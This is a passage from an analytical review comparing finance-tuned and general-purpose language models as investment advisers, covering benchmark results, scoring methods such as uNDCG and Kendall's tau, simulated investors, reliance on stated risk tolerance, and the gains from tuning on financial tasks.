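| Personalised rule | 61.09 | 64.85 | 56.28 | 50.34 |
| Fin-R1 | 56.39 | 58.66 | 51.04 | 51.13 |
| FinGPT-MT | 55.55 | 58.88 | 41.71 | 50.83 |
| Prudent rule | 54.10 | 60.49 | 20.84 | 48.38 |
| Neutral information | 53.96 | 60.99 | 15.37 | 48.67 |

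The personalised rule gave investors the best outcomes. The three general-purpose models were just behind it and within 0.02 points of one another, which suggests that the score depends mostly on a few sensible habits, such as matching risk to the client and limiting losses. A more capable model seems to gain little beyond that. Fin-R1 and FinGPT-MT had the same facts about each client as the personalised rule, but their clients did worse than those who got only information.

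Fin-R1's total score is 2.4 points higher than the neutral adviser's. Content (how it wrote) adds 3.6 points to its lead and business value (how investors behaved as customers) adds 0.5, but investor outcomes subtract 1.6. A client choosing on results alone would therefore do better with the neutral information.

Gong and colleagues convert differences in returns and losses into a 0–100 scale without giving the constants, so readers can't convert Fin-R1's 2.3-point deficit into a percentage return. They also don't say which score means "no effect", so Fin-R1's clients may have done better than they would have with no adviser, even though they did worse than with neutral information. The scores are averages of five runs, reported without a measure of spread. The general-purpose models' scores are close together, which suggests but doesn't prove that the noise is small.

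Fin-R1 scored highest on business value, but only 0.9 points above DeepSeek V4, so even a platform that cared only about this score would gain little by choosing it. The score partly depends on whether clients follow the advice and are satisfied with it, so an adviser can score well while its clients do badly.

### Where the gap between DeepSeek V4 and Fin-R1 comes from

DeepSeek V4's total is 6.6 points higher than Fin-R1's. Applying the weights to each part of the score gives:

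| Part of the score | Difference in score | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor outcomes | 5.43 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Business value | −0.90 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Content | 29.94 | 0.1 | 3.0 |

More than half of the gap therefore comes from what happened to investors' money, but this depends heavily on the weights. With equal weights, the gap would be 11.5 points, and nearly all of it would come from content.

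The content score depends on GPT-4o's judgement, which seems reasonably reliable. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77 for accuracy and 0.75 for personalisation, and judges from other model families ranked the advisers in nearly the same order. Longer replies did not score noticeably higher. The scores also showed no obvious bias towards OpenAI's own model, since GPT-5 had the lowest content score of the three general-purpose models.

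To get full marks for personalisation, an adviser had to adapt its advice to at least three kinds of client information, such as the account balance or recent losses, and address any worry the client expressed. A standard reply with the client's numbers inserted earned half marks. Fin-R1's content score of 51 is about what an adviser would get by always writing such replies, though a mixture of good and bad replies could produce the same average.

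The judge's scores do not affect the simulated trades, so an error by GPT-4o could not explain the 3.8 points from investor outcomes.

### Falling, flat and rising markets

Gong and colleagues divided the five years into a falling market until October 2022, a flat one until September 2024 and a rising one after that. They report only the total score for each period.

| Adviser | Falling | Flat | Rising |
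|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 62.1 | 57.5 | 47.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.7 | 57.2 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8 | 56.2 | 46.4 |
| Personalised rule | 61.0 | 51.5 | 45.3 |
| Fin-R1 | 56.9 | 42.7 | 33.1 |
| FinGPT-MT | 56.4 | 39.6 | 30.1 |
| Prudent rule | 53.8 | 49.8 | 40.7 |
| Neutral information | 52.8 | 49.7 | 40.5 |

The finance-tuned models beat neutral information only in the falling market. In the flat and rising markets, they finished 7 to 10 points below it. The scores for the three markets are useful only for comparing advisers within one market, because they do not average to the whole-period totals, most of which are higher than all three.

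Even the lead in the falling market may not reflect better outcomes for investors. If we assume that each adviser's content and business scores were about the same in all three periods, we can estimate investor outcomes by subtracting those scores from the total. On this estimate, Fin-R1 scores 59.4 in the falling market and the neutral adviser 59.3. In the other two markets, the finance-tuned models are 16 to 19 points behind. DeepSeek V4 also loses most of its advantage, scoring 42.1 in the rising market against the neutral adviser's 41.8.

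The finance-tuned models may have kept their clients in cash, which all clients held at the start. That would explain why these clients missed gains when the market rose, but they should then have lost less than the neutral adviser's clients when prices fell, and by this estimate they did not. Bad timing or a poor choice of funds could also be responsible. Gong and colleagues don't report what each adviser's clients held, so the cause is unclear.

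### Did tuning cause the poor results?

Fin-R1 has 7 billion parameters, and FinGPT-MT is a LoRA version of Llama 3 8B. The DeepSeek model tested was V4-Flash, the smaller of two V4 models. It has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. It is newer than Fin-R1 and about 40 times its size. Gong and colleagues included FinGPT-MT to test whether adapting a model to finance was enough for it to compete with stronger general-purpose models. It wasn't in this test, and the gap may be wider today, since OpenAI has already described GPT-5 as its previous model.

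The comparison with the rule-based advisers avoids the issue of model size, because a fixed rule has no parameters. It shows that Fin-R1 and FinGPT-MT were weak advisers even by a low standard, but their base models might have been as weak or weaker. Running the two missing base models through the same simulator would be an easy way to find out.

Tuning may have done some harm. Both models learned mainly from separate questions or short tasks, which could make a model worse at following what a client says over several turns. This training could equally have no effect on a small model that was never good at long conversations.

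The test conditions may also have put the finance-tuned models at a disadvantage. All advisers used the same prompting protocol, but Fin-R1's developers recommend a specific system prompt, as Dai and colleagues note. The conversations were presumably in Chinese, because Gong and colleagues mark their samples as translated. That could have hurt FinGPT-MT, whose base model learned mainly from English text. This explanation is less convincing for Fin-R1, which has a Chinese base model yet scored about the same on investor outcomes.

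Look-ahead bias could also have helped the newer models. The base models of Fin-R1 and FinGPT-MT came out in 2024, so their training data could have included little or nothing about the rising market. But DeepSeek V4's clients seem to have gained almost nothing over the neutral adviser's clients in that period, so look-ahead bias probably explains little of the gap.

### Would real investors respond in the same way?

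Language models can match how often a group of people trades without predicting what any one person will do. In *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people virtual money to invest at real market prices, then asked five models to predict each person's next trading day. The most accurate model correctly predicted whether a person would trade 79.2% of the time. A simple rule that anyone who traded today will trade tomorrow was right 79.8% of the time.

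GPT-5.6-Luna predicted trades on about 27% of days, close to the actual 25%, but only 55% of those predictions were correct. The models were worse at predicting what people would buy or sell. When He and colleagues followed three people's portfolios over time, two of the simulated portfolios ended within two percentage points of the real ones. The third lost 8.4%, while the real investor gained 11%.

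ShiJianBench only needs to be right about averages, and its four-agent investor is more elaborate than the prompts in that study. When Gong and colleagues replaced the four agents with one, the realism score fell from 0.884 to 0.725. They also tested the advisers with seven reduced versions of the simulator, including one in which the adviser's message no longer directly updated the investor's beliefs. The same group of advisers led every time, so the ranking doesn't depend on one detail of the design. But all the versions could share a fault if language models in general react to advice differently from people.

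Simulated investors may be easier to persuade than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same customer service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong, and many of them rated the service more generously. A real investor might ignore a bad recommendation from Fin-R1 that a simulated one would follow. ShiJianBench may therefore exaggerate the differences between advisers, even if it ranks them correctly. It also gives each adviser the client's profile, so it hardly tests whether a model would ask for missing facts.

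The model that plays the client also affects results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate on retail tasks by up to 9 percentage points. Gong and colleagues do not name the model that plays their investors. If it belongs to the same family as one of the advisers, it might be more easily persuaded by that adviser's style.

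### Other tests that use conversations

Few other studies test finance-tuned models in conversation. One is *UCFE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4o played the user and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the better of two conversations. A win raised a model's rating, and beating a higher-rated model raised it more. The resulting ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with human preferences.

Yang and colleagues tested finance-tuned models of 7 to 70 billion parameters alongside general-purpose models from the families they were built on, which is closer to a matched comparison than ShiJianBench. The pairing is not always exact, because XuanYuan3's nearest counterpart was Llama 3.1 70B, a newer version of its base model. Most of the tasks are an analyst's work, such as evaluating a company or a credit risk. In the tasks for members of the public, users ask about financial terms and regulations,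 or request a summary or a share-price prediction. Nobody invests based on the answers, so a high rating shows that a model is good to talk to about finance, but not that it gives good advice. *Conv-FinRe* (2026) is closer to an adviser's work, with an interview followed by repeated recommendations, but it covers only ten users.

*FinToolSyn* (2026) offers better evidence that tuning can improve how a model behaves in a conversation. The model must help a customer by calling software tools at the right moment and after any necessary checks. The paper reports that untuned base models often scored zero on a measure of this timing because they skipped steps such as a risk check. The best tuned model scored 74, against 44 for Claude 4.0 Sonnet, a much larger general-purpose model. A tuned version of Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters also beat GPT-4o in multi-turn conversations.

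The tuned models were trained on conversations generated for this purpose, so some gain on similar tasks is unsurprising. Still, advisers do need to check a client's risk profile before acting, and here a small model learned to do this more reliably than a large one. The test does not cover whether the product was right for the client.

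## Do finance-tuned models fit recommendations to the investor?

Asking about a client's risk profile helps only if the answer affects the recommendation. A model could ask every question on a regulator's list and still recommend the same portfolio to nervous and confident savers.

There is little evidence on whether finance-tuned models fit recommendations to the investor better than general-purpose ones. *Conv-FinRe* tested one finance-tuned model, XuanYuan3-70B, and six general-purpose models. XuanYuan3 was the best of the seven at predicting what investors would buy and the worst at ranking stocks by the investors' estimated preferences. A larger study of 32 models found that fine-tuned models respond less to the investor than others do, but they were not necessarily tuned on finance. Since *Conv-FinRe* didn't test XuanYuan3's base model, the effect of financial tuning on fit is still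 largely unknown.

### Ten investors and ten stocks

*Conv-FinRe* recruited ten people and gave each a questionnaire on finances, experience and attitude to risk, modelled on the American and European suitability rules. The participants then used an investment simulator with real share prices for ten large American companies, ranging from steady ones such as Procter & Gamble and Verizon to the volatile Tesla. The prices covered 30 trading days in August and September 2025, and each person made 23 decisions about what to buy.

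The researchers turned these records into conversations. Each begins with an invented interview that gives the investor's questionnaire answers in ordinary language. At every later step, three advisers recommend stocks, and the investor makes a choice and explains it. One adviser follows the investor's estimated preferences, another favours stocks that have recently risen, and the third tries to avoid risk. The model under test receives the interview, the conversation so far, a week of market data and the three advisers' recommendations, then ranks all ten stocks. With ten investors and 23 steps each, there are 230 cases.

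The participants never had these conversations, but three experts read one per participant and rated their plausibility at 8.1 out of 9 on average. The researchers also capped each reply at 126 tokens, which is enough for a ranking but leaves little room to explain it or ask the client a question.

### Estimating preferences from purchases

A record of purchases shows what people did, which may not be what suited them. The researchers therefore built another ranking from a utility formula:

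*U = m − av − bd*

For each stock, *m* is the average return over the past seven days, *v* is the variance and *d* is the largest fall from peak to trough. All three are standardised, so a positive number means above the average of the ten stocks. The investor's dislike of volatility is *a*, and their dislike of falls is *b*.

Suppose a fast-rising stock has a return of 1.5, a variance of 2 and a fall of 1.5, while a steadier one has 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. An investor with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1 gets a utility of 0.95 from the fast-rising stock and 0.65 from the steadier one. A more cautious investor, with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, gets −0.3 from the fast-rising stock and 1.0 from the steadier one, and so prefers the steadier one.

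The researchers couldn't observe *a* and *b* directly, so they inferred them from each person's purchases. They assumed that people usually, but not always, buy the stock that gives them the most utility, and that the chance of buying a stock is proportional to *eᵁ*. If the market held only the two stocks above, the first investor would buy the fast-rising one 57% of the time and the cautious investor 21% of the time. The researchers then searched for the values of *a* and *b* that made each person's actual purchases most probable, with a penalty for values far from zero.

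Experts put the resulting numbers into words, and the participants rated the accuracy of these descriptions 7.8 out of 9 on average. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the researchers did not check whether people would have rated somebody else's description just as highly.

The seven-day window is a bigger problem. A stock with a yearly volatility of 25% typically moves by about 1.6% a day, so its average daily return over seven days has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. An expected return of 8% a year is only about 0.03% a day. Last week's return is therefore almost useless for predicting next year's, yet it is the only source of reward in the formula. The penalty may make this worse because it pulls *a* and *b* towards zero, and an investor with both at zero cares only about last week's return.

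The formula also leaves out nearly everything in the questionnaire. If Mr Chen had taken part, he might have mentioned in the interview that he planned to buy an apartment in eighteen months. Unless that plan changed what he bought in the simulator, it would not have affected the utility ranking, and a model that took it into account would have scored no better.

### How uNDCG scores a ranking

The benchmark's main score, uNDCG, gives most credit for putting high-utility stocks near the top. It first adds up the utilities, dividing each by a number that grows with its place in the list:

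*DCG = Σ Uₖ / log₂(k + 1)*

where *Uₖ* is the utility of the stock in place *k*. It then divides the total by the total for the best possible ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

If three stocks have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, and the divisors for the three places are 1, 1.58 and 2, the best ranking scores 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 = 4.76. The reverse ranking, with the worst stock first and the best last, scores 1 + 1.26 + 1.5 = 3.76. Its normalized score is 3.76 / 4.76 = 0.79, which looks good. When all utilities are positive, even a bad ranking gets most of the total, which helps explain why random rankings in *Conv-FinRe* average 0.73.

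The scale also depends on where the utilities' zero is set. Utilities of 13, 12 and 11 express the same preferences as 3, 2 and 1, but the reversed ranking now scores 0.96. With utilities of 1, 0 and −1, it scores −1. If the researchers standardised the three parts of the formula in the usual way, the utilities of the ten stocks would average zero, and so would the score of a random ranking. The reported 0.73 suggests they shifted the utilities upwards before scoring, but the paper doesn't give the amount.

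A simple correction is to measure how much of the distance from a random ranking (0.73) to a perfect one (1) each model covered. Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model from Meta, scored 0.97 and so covered (0.97 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or about 89%. XuanYuan3 scored 0.92 and covered about 70%. The gap between the two models is substantial, although their original scores look nearly equal.

Kendall's tau avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the stocks. It is the share of all stock pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

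### What XuanYuan3 did differently

| Model | uNDCG | Agreement with utility ranking (tau) | Agreement with recent returns (tau) | Investor's choice ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 37% |
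| XuanYuan3-70B | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 54% |
| Random ranking | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10% |

XuanYuan3's top-ranked stock was the one the investor went on to buy 54% of the time, the highest rate of any model. But its rankings agreed less with the utility ranking than any other model's did. Of the 45 pairs that ten stocks make, XuanYuan3 ordered about 33 the same way as the utility ranking (a tau of 0.47), while Llama-3.3-70B matched about 39.

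Llama's lead is less impressive than it looks. Every model's agreement with the utility ranking is within 0.03 of its agreement with a ranking by recent returns, so a model could do well on utility by listing last week's best performers, which a careful adviser would not do. The researchers attribute this overlap to a market with strong trends. The prompt also included the recommendation of an adviser that followed the utility formula, and a model could have copied it.

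Agreement with the risk-avoiding adviser may matter more to a cautious client, and it was low for every model. The finance-tuned XuanYuan3 again did worst, at 0.15, but Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model of the same size, scored only 0.17. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 0.28.

### Do finance-tuned models copy the client's mistakes?

The researchers conclude that "domain-specific models tend to overfit transient user actions", meaning that finance-tuned models tend to treat a passing impulse as a lasting preference. Such a model might tell a client who bought Tesla on a whim that the stock suits them, and the client might then buy more.

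The best evidence comes from running the models with and without the earlier conversation. With the conversation, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B ranked stocks more closely in line with the investor's estimated utility. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B barely changed. XuanYuan3 got worse, perhaps because it was copying past purchases instead of working out the reasons for them.

But Qwen2.5-72B, which has no financial tuning, also got worse. It also came second at predicting purchases, with 50% against XuanYuan3's 54%. Each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 230 cases come from only ten people and each person's choices tend to be similar. One finance-tuned model is also too few to support a general claim about such models.

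The age of the models explains the pattern at least as well. The three that made good use of the history all came out in 2025, and the four that did not, including XuanYuan3, came out in 2024. Newer models may be better at drawing conclusions from a long conversation.

The right comparison for XuanYuan3 would be its base model, Llama 3 70B. Llama-3.3-70B, a later relative of the same size, has figures of 36% on purchases and 0.74 on utility, against 54% and 0.47 for XuanYuan3. If the original Llama 3 behaved like its successor, financial tuning would account for a large change in behaviour. Meta's later training could equally have produced the difference, since it also changed how the model follows instructions and handles long prompts. The weights of XuanYuan3 and its base model are both public, so other researchers could compare the two directly.

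The paper also offers a much more favorable interpretation of XuanYuan3's results, saying the model "acts as a seasoned human consultant" who respects what real investors want. But a model might be able to predict purchases without the understanding of the person that both interpretations assume is needed. People who buy a stock once often buy it again, so ranking the latest purchase first might get many hits. *Conv-FinRe* doesn't report how that rule would have done. When He and colleagues tried a similar rule for predicting whether people would trade, it matched the best language model.

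XuanYuan3's 54% might help a brokerage predict customers' next orders, but it is hard to count for or against the model's advice, because the customers' purchases may have been good or bad.

### Thirty-two models and 64 investors

Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 invented investors, who differed in their attitude to risk, home country, interest in sustainable investing, gender and investment experience. Testing this many models could show whether a pattern is general or specific to one model.

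Fine-tuned and smaller models adapted their portfolios to the investor less than foundation and larger models did, and their portfolios were harder to put into practice. Across all the models, portfolios generally took account of the important differences between investors, and would have performed about as well in the past as professionally managed benchmark portfolios.

This result agrees with those from ShiJianBench, where the two finance-tuned models finished behind the general-purpose ones. But it is weaker evidence against financial tuning than it appears, because "fine-tuned" describes any model with further training, whether in finance, conversation, programming or another language. The study's abstract does not specify what further training its fine-tuned models had, or how much less they responded to the investor. If most of them had extra training in conversation, the result has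 little bearing on a model like XuanYuan3.

Model size may also explain part of the difference. Small models cost much less to tune than large ones, so outside developers tend to tune small models. Separating the effect of tuning from the effect of size would require comparing tuned and general-purpose models of the same size.

Fit also depends on which client details a model responds to, and how strongly. A change in the client's stated risk tolerance should affect the portfolio, but Bakshi and colleagues found that models react to such changes two to three times as strongly as the reliability of the client's answer justifies. A model that responded somewhat less could give that client better advice. Gender shouldn't affect the portfolio if everything else is the same, and Fieberg and colleagues found no evidence that it did. But Choukhmane and colleagues, using requests written by real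 people, attribute about a third of the gap between the advice that men and women received to the model itself. Home country may matter for tax or currency, but some of the portfolios in the 32-model study leaned towards the investor's own country, as human investors' portfolios do, which usually means less diversification.

The characteristics that varied between the 64 investors did not include age, income, debt or the date when the investor would need the money. An earlier paper, *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich, 2023), reported that GPT-4's portfolios reflected risk tolerance but were "rather insensitive to the investment horizon". This weakness would hurt Mr Chen if he needed his savings in eighteen months.

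### Advice that depends on one answer

Ross and Lo use "heuristic collapse" to describe a decision that should depend on many facts but instead depends on one or two. Their April 2026 study covered four GPT models, none of them finance-tuned, so its results are a baseline that a finance-tuned model would have to beat.

The 1,000 invented clients were 25 to 75 years old, with incomes from $15,000 to $920,000, savings of up to $8.2 million and debts of up to $2 million. Their profiles also gave the number of dependents, marital status, education, investment experience, time horizon and one of four levels of risk tolerance. Ross and Lo used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the clients evenly over the range of each fact, to keep these facts almost unrelated. Among real people, older clients tend to have more savings and shorter horizons, so it is hard to tell whether an adviser is reacting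 to age, savings or horizon.

The products ranged from savings accounts and bonds to gold and cryptocurrency. Ross and Lo's statistical model of the portfolios explained 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's allocation to stocks. Their method requires a close fit. If a language model chose portfolios at random, its advice would look balanced because no fact would have much influence, but the statistical model would explain almost none of the variation.

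The table gives the share of the predictive weight that stated risk tolerance carried, with and without web search.

| Model | Stocks, no search | Stocks, with search | Bonds, no search | Bonds, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 39% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | 52% | 43% |

The models mostly recommended stocks to clients who called themselves aggressive and bonds to clients who called themselves conservative. Age and time horizon had some influence. GPT-5.4 relied on risk tolerance less than GPT-4o did, but the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did too, so using a more capable model doesn't seem to be enough to fix this overreliance.

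Relying heavily on one fact is sometimes reasonable. For example, whether the client was saving for education carried 84% of the weight in GPT-4o's allocation to tax-advantaged accounts and 73% in GPT-5.4's. This makes sense because one of the products was a college savings plan, which is no use to a client with no education to pay for.

Giving clients different portfolios doesn't prove that a model uses their whole profiles. Ross and Lo measured how much any two clients' portfolios overlapped, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). GPT-4o's portfolios overlapped least, averaging 0.26, compared with 0.33 to 0.38 for the GPT-5.4 models. Yet GPT-4o relied most heavily on risk tolerance. Two friends could receive very different portfolios and conclude that the advice was personal, even though their answers about risk tolerance had caused most of the difference.

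### Is it wrong to follow risk tolerance?

Some economists would defend the models. Ross and Lo note that Fieberg and colleagues saw the same reliance on risk tolerance and considered it broadly appropriate under modern portfolio theory. The simplest version of that theory does support them. If a client divides money between cash and one risky fund, the share in the fund that gives the highest mean-variance utility is

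*w = (μ − r) / (γσ²)*

where *γ* is again the client's aversion to risk. If the fund is portfolio A from the earlier example, with a return (*μ*) of 7%, volatility (*σ*) of 14% and cash paying 2% (*r*), a client with *γ* = 4 should hold about 64% in the fund and a client with *γ* = 6 about 43%. Nothing else about the client enters the formula, so an adviser who looked only at risk aversion would be doing exactly what it prescribes.

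The formula assumes that the savings are all the client has and that he won't need them before the period ends. But most people also have future wages. A 30-year-old with a secure job can make up for a bad year in the market by saving more later, while a 64-year-old with the same savings and attitude to risk has little time left to do so. Debts and dependents also make losses harder to bear. Ross and Lo therefore distinguish willingness to take risk from capacity for it. Suitability rules require an adviser to consider both, but the models' recommendations depended almost entirely on willingness.

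The defence is also weak because a client's answer to a question is not the same as *γ*. Ross and Lo point out that people overstate their tolerance for risk when markets are rising and understate it after losses. A model that relies on the answer will tend to recommend the most stocks after prices have risen.

I find this side of the argument more convincing, though the other facts may matter more than the study suggests. The weights are relative, so age could change a portfolio noticeably and still have a small weight if risk tolerance changed it much more. The profiles also put each client in a named risk category, which gives a model an easy rule to follow. When Choukhmane and colleagues prompted GPT-5.2 with requests in people's own words, the share of stocks it recommended did fall with age.

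Other work suggests that the problem extends beyond OpenAI's models. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) had GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 choose a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio for the same invented investors. All three relied mainly on risk tolerance and time horizon, and age had some effect. This is better than relying on risk tolerance alone, because a client's time horizon is part of their capacity for risk. *One Advisor for the Whole World*, a working paper from the SAFE research institute in Frankfurt, posed one portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries, using each country's language. The advice was nearly the same everywhere, although the explanations referred to local conditions. The models also did not account for the household's balance sheet, even when the question included it.

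### What web search changed

Giving a model current information is the main alternative to tuning it, and Ross and Lo also tested whether web search would make the advice more personal. The models never used the search tool when it was only offered, and used it for 0.7% of clients when encouraged to. Ross and Lo then required the models to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions.

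The effect was uneven. In GPT-4o, the weight of risk tolerance on cash and savings fell from 82% to 42%, but its weight on bonds barely changed. In GPT-5.4 Mini, the weight of risk tolerance on stocks and bonds rose. According to the paper's main text, GPT-4o's allocation to stocks became 16% more concentrated on a few facts with search, but the appendix figures imply a fall of about that size. The reported increase is probably a sign error.

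The GPT-5.4 models' portfolios also became more alike across clients. For GPT-5.4 itself, the average overlap between clients' portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43. Ross and Lo suggest that the models came to recommend the same current products to everyone. This is plausible because an interest rate or a market forecast is the same for every client, so it gives no reason to treat clients differently.

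Two LLM judges compared the explanations GPT-5.4 wrote with and without search for 100 clients. They preferred the version with search for depth 83% of the time and for specific detail 72% of the time. They preferred it for fit to the client only 37% of the time and mostly called a tie. A reader would probably have found the explanations with search better, even though the portfolios had become less individual. For GPT-4o, the judges more often preferred the version without search when comparing detail, depth and fit to the client. They called a tie 90% of the time on the use of current market information.

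Ross and Lo leave the effect of fine-tuning to future research. Their method would suit a comparison between a finance-tuned model and its base model, since it needs only the invented profiles and the two models' answers. If the tuning helped, the tuned model's portfolios would depend less on the client's answer about risk than the base model's, and would hold fewer stocks for clients who have heavy debts or need the money soon. The statistical model would also have to predict the tuned model's portfolios about as well as it predicts the base model's, or the apparent improvement could be noise.

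## On which financial tasks does a tuned model beat the model it was built from?

Few tests of investment advice compare a tuned model with its base model, but researchers have made this comparison on many other financial tasks. Tuning helps most when the answer has a fixed form and the training examples closely resemble the test questions, as in labelling news or company accounts. Results are much less consistent on tasks that take several steps. Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1-7B have the same base model, and both scored below it on multi-step calculations. On finding errors in documents, DianJin-R1-7B beat the base model and Fin-R1 did worse.

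### Labelling news and company accounts

Wang and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA and tested it before and after on the 19 datasets of *FinLoRA*. They trained a separate adapter (a set of added weights) for each of nine task categories and used the matching adapter in each test. Training took about 15 hours on four workstation graphics cards and cost roughly $15.50. They also tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small general-purpose model, through Google's tuning service.

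| Task (% correct) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama, tuned | Gemini Flash Lite | Gemini, tuned | GPT-4o, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News sentiment (FPB) | 68.7 | 85.6 | 81.0 | 87.6 | 81.1 |
| Type of name in a sentence | 48.9 | 98.1 | 65.1 | 97.3 | 52.1 |
| Accounting tags (FiNER) | 21.3 | 74.1 | 63.9 | 80.3 | 72.3 |
| Accounting tags (FNXL) | 3.6 | 23.6 | 37.8 | 48.0 | 42.4 |
| Finding a value in an XBRL file | 52.5 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 97.0 |
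| Analyst exam, level I | 13.3 | 86.7 | 55.6 | 52.2 | 63.3 |
| Analyst exam, level II | 19.5 | 88.3 | 56.7 | 51.1 | 55.8 |
| Average score, all 19 datasets | 37.1 | 74.7 | 59.0 | 71.1 | 63.4 |

Tuning doubled Llama's average score and raised it above that of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Gemini started with a higher average than Llama and gained 12 points. On some tasks it had almost no room to improve. For example, the untuned model already found the right value in an XBRL file 98% of the time.

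The exam scores probably have little to do with financial knowledge. Analyst exam questions offer three options, so guessing would score about 33%, yet untuned Llama scored 13% on level I. Wang and colleagues counted a reply as correct only if it matched the key exactly, so Llama probably lost many marks for the form of its answers. Tuning can fix that quickly, but it is unlikely to have taught Llama the subject, because the level I training set had only 180 questions. Gemini, which already scored well above guessing before tuning, gained nothing on any of the exam's three levels. Tuned Llama scored 88% on level II, 32 points above GPT-4o, which suggests that some test questions closely resembled training questions.

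The gain from tuning can shrink sharply when the task changes slightly. In both tagging tests, FiNER and FNXL, the model must pick the accounting tag for a number in a company report, but only FiNER came with training examples. Tuning raised Llama's score by 53 points on FiNER and by 20 on FNXL, where the tuned model still scored well below untuned GPT-4o.

Tuning did little to improve answers to open questions about company reports in the FinanceBench dataset. Answers are scored by how close their meaning is to a reference answer, with a maximum of 1. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.51, while Gemini's slipped from 0.55 to 0.54. Wang and colleagues blame the messy text of scanned reports, which lacks the labels in XBRL files. The training set also had only 86 examples, and the answers have no fixed form. Advice to a client about his savings is more like these answers than like an accounting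 tag.

### Continued pretraining on company filings

In an early matched test of continued pretraining, *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models* (2023) compared FinPythia with Pythia, the open model it was built from. FinPythia did better on financial tasks and learned about financial events from after 2021. Its predictions of financial text improved sharply at the start of this training and then levelled off.

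Ponnock (2025), in *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, found the same pattern in newer models. The training text was 400 million tokens from ten years of American company filings, and the models were versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The measure was loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next:

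*L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position *i*, and *N* is the number of tokens. A fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9, for example, means that the typical probability rose from 13.5% to 15%. Loss on filings fell throughout the training, mostly within the first 200 million tokens, and roughly followed a power law:

*L ≈ aT⁻ᵇ*

where *T* is the number of tokens seen. Ponnock describes *b* as far below 1. If it were 0.01, doubling the amount of text would reduce the loss by only 0.7%.

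Loss on Wikipedia text changed by only about 0.01, so the models did not become noticeably worse at predicting general prose. They could still have become worse at other skills an adviser needs, such as following instructions or keeping track of a conversation. Ponnock did not test either model on a task and says that this still needs to be done.

*FinLoRA* also tests whether tuning made the model forget what it already knew. Wang and colleagues gave the base model and eight adapters MMLU, a general exam with four options per question. All nine scored 22.9%, slightly worse than guessing. On school mathematics problems, they all scored between 1% and 2%. The base model did so badly on both tests that they can't detect a loss, so the results don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that tuning caused no serious forgetting.

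### Training a financial model in stages

In *Demystifying Domain-adaptive Post-training for Financial LLMs*, Ke, Ming and colleagues (2025) tried to give their 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-Fin, financial knowledge without damaging its ability to follow instructions. They combined continued pretraining and instruction tuning in one stage, so the model kept training on requests and answers while it learned from financial text. They then trained it on pairs of better and worse reasoning, which they chose with the help of a second model that checked individual steps. Salesforce's own account, *What is FINDAP?*, presents preventing forgetting as one of the method's main advantages.

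*Domain-adaptive Post-training For Financial LLMs*, a set of slides by Ke, compares Llama-Fin with GPT-4o. On two tests of news sentiment, Llama-Fin scored 91 and 95 against GPT-4o's 82 and 69. On open questions from FinanceBench, it led by only 54.0 to 51.3. Llama-Fin scored 54 on predicting whether a share would rise or fall, where a coin toss would get about 50. GPT-4o's worst result was 17 on a credit-scoring task with two possible answers. This is far worse than guessing, so the score probably reflects the format of its replies.

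These highlights leave out the base model. But Llama-Fin beat GPT-4o on sentiment despite being smaller, so tuning probably produced much of its lead. In *FinLoRA*, untuned Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Llama-Fin's base, scored only 69% and 47% on the same two sentiment tests, though with different prompts.

Stages of training can also work against one another. Kakimoto and Yanagisawa's *Staged Continual Adaptation of Multimodal Foundation Models for Japanese Financial Documents* tested an 8-billion-parameter model after each of three phases of training on company disclosures. The model got its best score on each test after a different phase. A developer who picks the version that reads reports best may therefore get one that is worse at another task, and can't know which version gives the best advice without testing that too.

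### Multi-step financial reasoning

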